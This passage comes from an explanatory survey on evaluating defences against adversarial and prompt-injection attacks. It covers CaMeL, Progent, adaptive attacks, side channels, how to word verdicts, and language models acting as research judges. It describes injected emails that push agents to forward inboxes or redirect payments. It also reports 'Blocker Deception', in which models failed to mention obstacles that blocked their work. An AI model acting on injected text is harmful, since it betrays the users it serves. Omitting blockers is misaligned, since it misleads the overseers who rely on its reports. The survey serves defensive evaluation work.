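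Each extra check is also another chance to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. DistilBERT accepted 98.3% of safe prompts when the procedure removed blocks of up to 30 tokens. Llama 2 made more mistakes as the blocks grew, and Kumar and colleagues tested it only up to 12 tokens. They also tested a faster version that checks a random 30% of the shortened prompts. It caught more than 90% of GCG attacks, but it has no certificate because it may skip the shortened prompt that has the whole attack removed.

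The certificate covers only added tokens. A reworded request is a new prompt, which the filter may not flag. DistilBERT's perfect score is weak evidence about such prompts, because its training and test prompts came from the same dataset. A filter that flagged everything would also have a certified accuracy of 100%, so the figure means little without the accuracy on safe prompts. The certificate also gives no guarantee about the model's answer once the filter has accepted a prompt.

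### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Stronger guarantees are possible against prompt injection, because the harm usually comes from an action, which ordinary code carries out. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to SQL injection, in which a database treats a user's input as part of a command. Programmers solved SQL injection by fixing the structure of the command before inserting the input, rather than by trying to recognise malicious inputs. Natural language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so an *out-of-band* defence enforces the separation outside the model.

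CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one such defence. It splits the agent's work between two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out the plan:

1. A planner model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. As *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) explains, the planner never sees what the tools return.
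2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When a step needs information from untrusted text, a second, quarantined model extracts it. This model makes no decisions about what to do.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its origin and with who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send meeting notes to the address in a colleague's last email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the notes. An attacker who controls the email may get the quarantined model to return a false address, but cannot add a step that forwards the user's inbox. Whether the notes go to the false address depends on the policy, which might require every recipient to be in the user's contacts.

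Even an attacker with complete control of the quarantined model cannot change the steps of the plan or make a tool call that the policy forbids. This guarantee holds only if the interpreter works correctly, the labels are right and the user's request is trustworthy. The last condition fails if the user pastes text from a malicious web page into the request.

CaMeL can still leak information through side channels. Its developers demonstrated two, one of which uses errors. If a plan stops with an error only when a private value meets some condition, anyone who can see whether the later steps ran learns something about that value. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that Python's error handling is one of several features that prevent strong guarantees about where information flows. CaMeL's developers also do not claim that it stops attacks that alter only text, so a malicious document can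 still lead to a misleading summary.

Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates office, banking, travel and messaging work, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. No injection within its threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens, and developers have to rebuild their agent to use it. Tasks are hardest when untrusted text has to determine the action, such as adding an event to a calendar if an email turns out to be an invitation. CaMeL asks the user to approve the action in these cases.

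### Limiting tool calls by rules

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) adds a check between an agent and its tools without changing the agent. Its policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool under stated conditions. For example, a rule might allow the agent to send Slack messages, but only to Alice. For each call, Progent checks the forbidding rules first, then the allowing ones, and blocks the call if no rule applies.

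A language model writes the first policy from the user's request, before the agent has read any untrusted text. But this policy may be too narrow. In an example from Shi and colleagues, the user asks the agent to carry out a to-do list in an email, so the first policy allows only a search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of recent emails to Slack, which needs more permissions. One of those emails contains an injected instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger, which would also need a new permission.

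The language model proposes changes to the policy as the agent works, and an injection might fool it. Progent therefore passes each proposal to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula can be true. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the solver checks whether

A(P_new) ⊆ A(P_old)

A new policy takes effect automatically if it only removes permissions or leaves them unchanged, but needs approval if it would allow something new. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, whatever the language models do. In AgentDojo, only 6% of the updates needed approval.

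The guarantee does not ensure that the policy is good. If a rule lets the agent pay the user's landlord but sets no limit on the amount, an injection can raise the payment without breaking any rule. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions required for the task, so they removed two AgentDojo attacks that persuade the agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. Like CaMeL, Progent does not protect the agent's text output. If a user installs Progent as a separate proxy, it also misses tools built into the agent.

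These are the results on AgentDojo for an agent running GPT-4o:

| Setting | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| No defence | 39.9% |
| Progent, first policy never changes | 2.5% |
| Progent, every new permission approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Progent, a careful person reviews the first policy and every new permission | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report a main attack success rate of 1.0%. To imitate a careless user, they approved every new permission automatically, which removes the protection the solver provides. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well a language model wrote the policies, and the proof contributes little to it. On a second benchmark, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and handwritten rules stopped them all.

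### Adaptive attacks on out-of-band defences

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, and the filters and trained models in the twelve-defence study had also looked strong against fixed attacks. There is some evidence from adaptive attacks. Shi and colleagues tried three attacks meant to corrupt Progent's policy updates, and these raised the attack success rate only slightly. Progent also resisted the adapted attack in *AutoDojo*.

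In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues proposed a protocol for testing such defences independently. The attacker knows the policy and tries to optimise the injected text against the defence, disguise where data came from, persuade the user to approve an action, and find side channels. The evaluator reports the attack success rate, the share of tasks completed, how often the defence asks for approval, and how much computation it adds.

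Their first run covered only part of this protocol. They tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo applications and repeated everything three times. Their adaptive attack presented the harmful action as a routine part of the task so that the policy writer would allow it.

| Application | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, Progent, fixed attack |
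|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Office work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack was weaker than the fixed one on average. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the milder wording meant for the policy writer also made the agent less likely to obey. If we take the stronger attack for each application, the average is 4.8%.

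The banking results are the best evidence for Progent, since attack success fell by nine tenths and the agent completed as many tasks as before. On Slack, the agent completed less than half as many tasks, so some of the protection may come from the agent doing less. The office results show only the defence's drawbacks, because the undefended agent already ignored the injections. The defended runs also needed about 15 times as many language model calls per task.

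Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which builds security tools of this kind, and they call the results preliminary. They did not try an optimised attack or one that uses only permitted actions. The latter could succeed without contradicting Progent's guarantee, and its success would show that the policy allowed too much.

### Cheaper proofs for the surrounding code

The guarantees of CaMeL and Progent also assume that the code enforcing them has no bugs. Proving code correct now takes much less work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Such proofs used to take experts years.

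According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points, which are places where testers feed inputs to a library. The proofs show that the program exits normally, without a crash or memory error, on inputs under 64 MB in a modelled computing environment.

*Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) explains that language models are suited to writing proofs because a small, trusted program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so a model can make mistakes and try again.

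The code around a language model suits such proofs because its requirements can be exact. Progent, for example, must not let a tool call through unless the policy allows it. AI is already finding bugs in such code. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe how Boris Cherny of Anthropic had Claude Opus 5.5 write a formal version of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, which led to 16 sets of fixes. But they stress that finding bugs does not show that the code is correct, and that a proof covers only the written specification and model of the program.

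These methods help much less with the language model itself. One could prove that the software running it never crashes, but that proof would not cover the model's choice of tool call, which depends on billions of learned weights. We also have no exact definition of following the user's intentions and ignoring an attacker's, so there is no clear property to prove.

### Writing the policy

A policy replaces the user's intentions with exact rules about which accounts an agent may pay, whether a private document may leave the company and when the agent must ask first. A person has to decide whether those rules are right. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand.

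A language model can write a useful first draft, as the 2.5% result shows. Human review reduced that figure to zero, but Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would reject a malicious address. Real users may approve requests without reading them, especially if requests are frequent.

Progent also lets an organisation set fixed rules that the policy for a single task cannot override, so users have fewer decisions to make during a task. The solver could also help check a policy. If someone writes a requirement as a policy, such as "pay only the accounts on this list", the solver can determine whether another policy allows anything beyond it. Showing that it does not would be a proof about every possible injection, without running an attack, but someone still has to decide which accounts belong on the list.

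## Deciding when to stop and how to word the verdict

After running the attacks and proofs, an evaluator has to decide whether to keep looking and what to report. This is fairly easy if an attack succeeded, because anyone can check it. If every attack failed, the verdict depends on how likely those attacks were to succeed against a weak defence.

### How much a failed attack proves

Call a defence weak if its true robust accuracy is far below the figure its authors report. Let w be the probability that the defence is weak, as the evaluator sees it before the attack, and let d be the chance that the attack would expose a weak defence. If the attack fails, the probability of weakness becomes

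P(weak | attack failed) = w(1 − d) / (w(1 − d) + 1 − w)

A failed attack multiplies the odds that the defence is weak by 1 − d, so an attack that had no chance of working (d = 0) leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose, for illustration, that the evaluator starts with w = 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. This is not harsh for a field in which only a handful of claims out of hundreds have held up.

| Chance of exposing a weak defence | Odds of weakness after a failure | Probability of weakness |
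|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 0.21 | 3.2 to 1 | 76% |
| 0.80 | 0.8 to 1 | 44% |
| 0.99 | 0.04 to 1 | 4% |

The second row corresponds to the best agent in the first AutoAdvExBench results, which broke 21% of the real defences. If all of those defences were breakable, a failure by that agent was almost no evidence of robustness. The third row is a cautious estimate for the experts in the 2020 study. They broke all thirteen defences they picked, but their long-run success rate could still be as low as about 80%. If they had failed on a fourteenth, the evaluator would still see a 44% chance that it was weak.

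Several failed attacks are stronger evidence of robustness than one only if the attacks would fail for different reasons. If two unrelated attacks each have a 70% chance of exposing a weak defence, and both fail, the odds that the defence is weak are multiplied by 0.09. If both attacks have the same fault, the second failure adds no evidence and the factor stays at 0.3. In their 2019 advice on evaluation, Carlini and colleagues warn against running nearly identical attacks, such as PGD and the Basic Iterative Method, which is PGD without the random starting point.

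### Making a failure more informative

Nobody knows d for a new defence, but an evaluator can raise it and estimate it roughly. The diagnostic checks described earlier help with both. Carlini and colleagues also recommend trying any new attack on defences that others have broken, or on a deliberately weakened model. An attack that breaks 18 of 20 such models has an estimated d of 0.9. This estimate is probably too high, because researchers developed their attacks on those older defences and the new one may differ from all of them.

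The evaluator can also remove the components of the defence meant to provide security and attack what remains. If the stripped model still looks robust, the attack is probably flawed. Resistance to an attack used in adversarial training is weaker evidence of robustness, since the network may have learned to resist that attack in particular.

Running an attack for more steps breaks more images, up to the point where doubling the number of steps breaks no others. Other attacks may still succeed at that point, and an attack with a badly chosen loss can stop improving very early. The attacker also isn't limited to the evaluator's compute budget. Carlini and colleagues write that few reasonable threat models allow an attacker 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

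Releasing code raises d because outsiders can spend their time attacking the defence instead of rebuilding it. Athalye and colleagues took five times as long to rebuild the ICLR 2018 defences as to attack the rebuilt versions. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask authors to release the exact model they evaluated, with a one-line command that runs the whole defence on an input. Even then, years in public add no evidence of robustness if nobody has tried to break the defence.

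An independent evaluator helps because someone who wants the attack to work will keep repairing it after the first failure.

### An invented defence, from first attack to verdict

This example defence and its figures are invented. Its authors claim that it protects a classifier of small colour photographs against L∞ changes of up to 8/255. All tests use the same 1,000 images, of which the model classifies 880 correctly when they are unmodified. The authors run PGD, an outside team runs a standard suite and then an attack adapted to the defence, and finally a verifier checks which images it can certify at the same budget.

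Different attacks break different images, so the evaluators score each image by its worst result:

accuracy under all attacks = (1/N) Σᵢ minₐ cᵢ(a)

Here cᵢ(a) is 1 if the model classifies image i correctly under attack a, and 0 if it doesn't. The unmodified image counts as one of the attacks.

| Test | Correct under this test alone | Correct under every test so far |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | 880 | 880 |
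| Authors' PGD | 620 | 620 |
| Standard suite | 594 | 580 |
| Adapted attack | 229 | 210 |

PGD broke 14 images that the suite missed, and 19 images withstood the adapted attack but not the earlier ones. The accuracies to report are therefore 62%, 58% and 21%. The verifier certifies 90 of the 210 surviving images, or 9% of the total.

Taking the worst result is fair for a deterministic defence, because extra attacks cannot break an image that is robust. But a randomised defence may occasionally misclassify any image, so evaluators should save each altered image and rerun the defence on it several times before counting it as broken.

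The 1,000 images are a sample, and another sample would give slightly different figures. For a measured share p of N images, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/N)

With 1,000 images, the 95% margin of error is 3.1 percentage points either way for a robust accuracy of 58%, 2.5 points for 21%, and 1.8 points for 9%. With only 100 images, the margin at 21% would be about 8 points. The drop from 62% under PGD to 58% under the suite is real, even though it is barely larger than the margin, because both figures come from the same images and the suite broke 40 that had survived PGD.

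Sampling error is small here compared with the error from using a weak attack. The suite's figure was 37 points too high, about twelve times its 3-point sampling margin. Papers that report robust accuracy as "58 ± 3%" account only for sampling error.

At each stage, the evidence supports a different sentence:

| Evidence so far | What the evaluators can write |
|---|---|
| Authors' PGD | "Robust accuracy on these images is at most 62%. Only the authors have attacked the defence." |
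| Standard suite | "Robust accuracy is at most 58%. No outside attack has yet taken account of how the defence works." |
| Adapted attack | "Robust accuracy is at most 21%, so the claimed 62% is wrong." |
| Certificates | "Robust accuracy is between 9% and 21%." |

For new images of the same kind, sampling error widens the last range to roughly 7–24%. All four sentences also need to state the norm and the budget. Leaving out "at most" and writing "The defence has 58% robust accuracy" would present an upper bound as a measurement.

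The wording is harder if the adapted attack fails. Suppose that it, like the suite, had left robust accuracy at 58%. The evaluators could then write, "Robust accuracy is at most 58%. A team that has broken similar defences spent three weeks on attacks designed for this one, and none lowered accuracy further." That would be a much stronger result for the defence than 58% from the suite alone.

Developers of language models sometimes word their results this way. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI expanded its account of the limits of its alignment tests. It now writes in the change log that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

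### When to stop looking

For the invented defence, when to stop depends on what the verdict is for. To test the claim of 62%, the evaluators can stop at 21%, or much earlier, as soon as a valid attack brings accuracy well below 62%. If someone wants the true figure, further attacks and longer verifier runs can concentrate on the 120 images still undecided, since attacks have broken 790 and the verifier has certified 90. That search is complete only if the upper and lower bounds meet.

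When no attack has worked, the evaluator can compare the cost of another attempt with its chance of changing the verdict. Another attempt is worthwhile if

P(weak) × d × (cost of a wrong verdict) > cost of the attempt

Suppose there is a 44% chance that a defence is weak, and the next attack would expose a weak defence half the time. The attack then has a 22% chance of changing the verdict. If it costs $20,000, it is worth running when a mistaken verdict would cost more than about $91,000. These inputs are guesses, but the calculation shows why the developer of a spam filter might reasonably stop testing sooner than the developer of a self-driving car.

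The evaluator should choose the stopping rule before seeing the results. More attacks can only lower the measured robust accuracy of a deterministic defence, so stopping early can only favour the defence. Authors have a reason to stop after the first failed attack, while outside attackers have a reason to stop after the first success. Stopping after a success is less likely to make the verdict wrong, but it may leave the upper bound on robust accuracy much too high.

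### What to report

A reader needs enough information to estimate d and to run the tests again. Most of these items come from the advice of Carlini and colleagues, with additions for evaluations by outsiders and AI agents:

- The threat model, with the norm, the budget and a justification for anything the defender keeps secret.
- Clean accuracy. If the defence can reject inputs, the report should also show how many clean inputs it rejects at different thresholds.
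- Every kind of attack tried, including those that failed, with its settings and how the evaluator chose them. A short table of varied, carefully tuned attacks is more useful than a long one of near-copies.
- The computation spent, and what happened when the evaluator doubled it.
- Who attacked, for how long, with what access, and who paid them.
- Anything left out, such as images, types of attack or parts of the system.
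- The lowest figure anyone has found for each earlier defence in a comparison. If a defence claimed 99% accuracy and a later attack reduced it to 80%, the figure to print is 80%.
- The code, the trained model and the altered inputs.

Two recent evaluations of language models each give a good example of one item. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), from an organisation that tests models for biological risks, states which versions of the model the team had and when it did the work. The team had access from 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished on 13 November. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that the models ran with their cyber safeguards off, so its results do not describe the public versions. Without that note, readers might have mistaken a measurement of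 the models' ability for a verdict on their safeguards.

### Who should make the judgement

The people and programs that could judge a defence differ in what they cost and in what they gain from each answer.

| Judge | Cost | Incentive | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | Low, because they have the code and know the design | To find the defence robust | None |
| Reviewers | Low, because they mostly read | Little either way | Good, but they depend on the authors' experiments |
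| Outside experts | High, such as $20,000 for 144 hours of attacks on one defence | To find a break they can publish or get paid for | Good, unless the developer controls access or pay |
| AI agents | From under $4 per defence to $100,000 for one hard problem | Whatever their scoring rewards | Depends on who sets the task and decides when to stop |

Authors know best where their defence might fail, but they have spent months trying to make it work. Carlini and colleagues tell them to switch to trying to show that it is useless, and quote Richard Feynman's warning that "you are the easiest person to fool". Authors are more dependable when they check other people's attacks. Fort, for example, found the budget error in the attack on his own defence.

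Reviewers can notice a missing test or an odd result, but all thirteen defences in the 2020 study had passed review. Reading a design is a poor substitute for attacking it in ordinary computer security too. AISI built a test network with no deliberately planted way in, and the network had gone through a security design review, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both solved it.

Outside experts have the best record, but they are scarce and often depend on the developer for access. A developer can also respond to their findings in ways that make the next test less informative. SecureBio found that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, running without its separate biological filters, rarely refused requests about evading screening. All the versions with production safeguards refused every request. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request in the same test. Because OpenAI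 made the update in response to that test, new requests would better show how far the fix extends.

Some researchers want agent-run attacks as a minimum bar because AI agents can attack every new defence cheaply. The agents have no reputation to protect, but their reports need checking. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, it said that in two tests the models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". An evaluating agent with this fault could report that an attack failed when the defence had never loaded, so the evaluator should check the logs of failed attacks as well as successful ones.

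Rules can change some of these incentives. RobustBench's "unverified" label gives authors a reason to share their models, and the verifier competition's penalty for wrong answers discourages overclaiming.

### Language models as judges of research

Reviewers and developers may also want a language model's opinion on whether an evaluation was thorough. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well models judge research when no score can decide the answer.

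Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, three for each of 45 questions. For each question, four of ten researchers, who had between six months and four years of experience, scored the three proposals from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had given scores at least two points apart. The model being tested has to pick the proposal that this researcher preferred.

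Baig and colleagues estimate that other experienced researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The models scored from about 41% to 60%. With 92 pairs, guessing would usually give a score from about 40% to 60%, and only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored above that range, by a very small margin.

Some of the models' errors would matter to anyone using them as reviewers. Swapping the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question it was written for, despite instructions not to. Hiding the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

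The researchers were also unreliable judges before discussion, when they agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Agreement reached 68% only among judgements they were strongly confident in after discussion, and selecting pairs with a large gap in scores raised it further. Across all levels of confidence, discussion did not improve agreement. The 77% figure therefore applies to the clearer cases. In 17% of the disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 23% they had different expectations about how a technique or a future AI would behave.

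A reader of the online post about *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor Fable 5 had enough time. People spent roughly ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, while Fable 5 wrote little and could not search the web. More effort seems to help Fable 5, since its accuracy was 48% at the lowest effort setting and 60% at the highest.

These results apply only partly to judging an evaluation. None of the judgements in *TASTE* was about whether a defence had been attacked well enough, and a model reviewing an evaluation can rerun the attack, check the budget and count the broken images. Other questions remain after these checks, such as whether an unusual component is hiding the gradient or whether three weeks of failed attacks are enough. These are closer to the questions in *TASTE*, so the results are a reason not to rely on a model's opinion alone when answering them. The results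 are not evidence that the same model would be bad at finding an attack, because it can test its guesses there.

Judgements about defences are also easier to check than judgements about proposals, because a later attack may show who was right. A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* suggested a test that uses this. The organisers would ask a model whose training ended just after the release of DiffPure, a defence that cleans images with a diffusion model, how to attack that defence. They would then compare its answer with DiffAttack, a method that later worked. People who did not know the outcome could take the same test. It would measure the ability to see what nobody has tried yet, which is the skill an evaluator needs most when every attack so far has failed.
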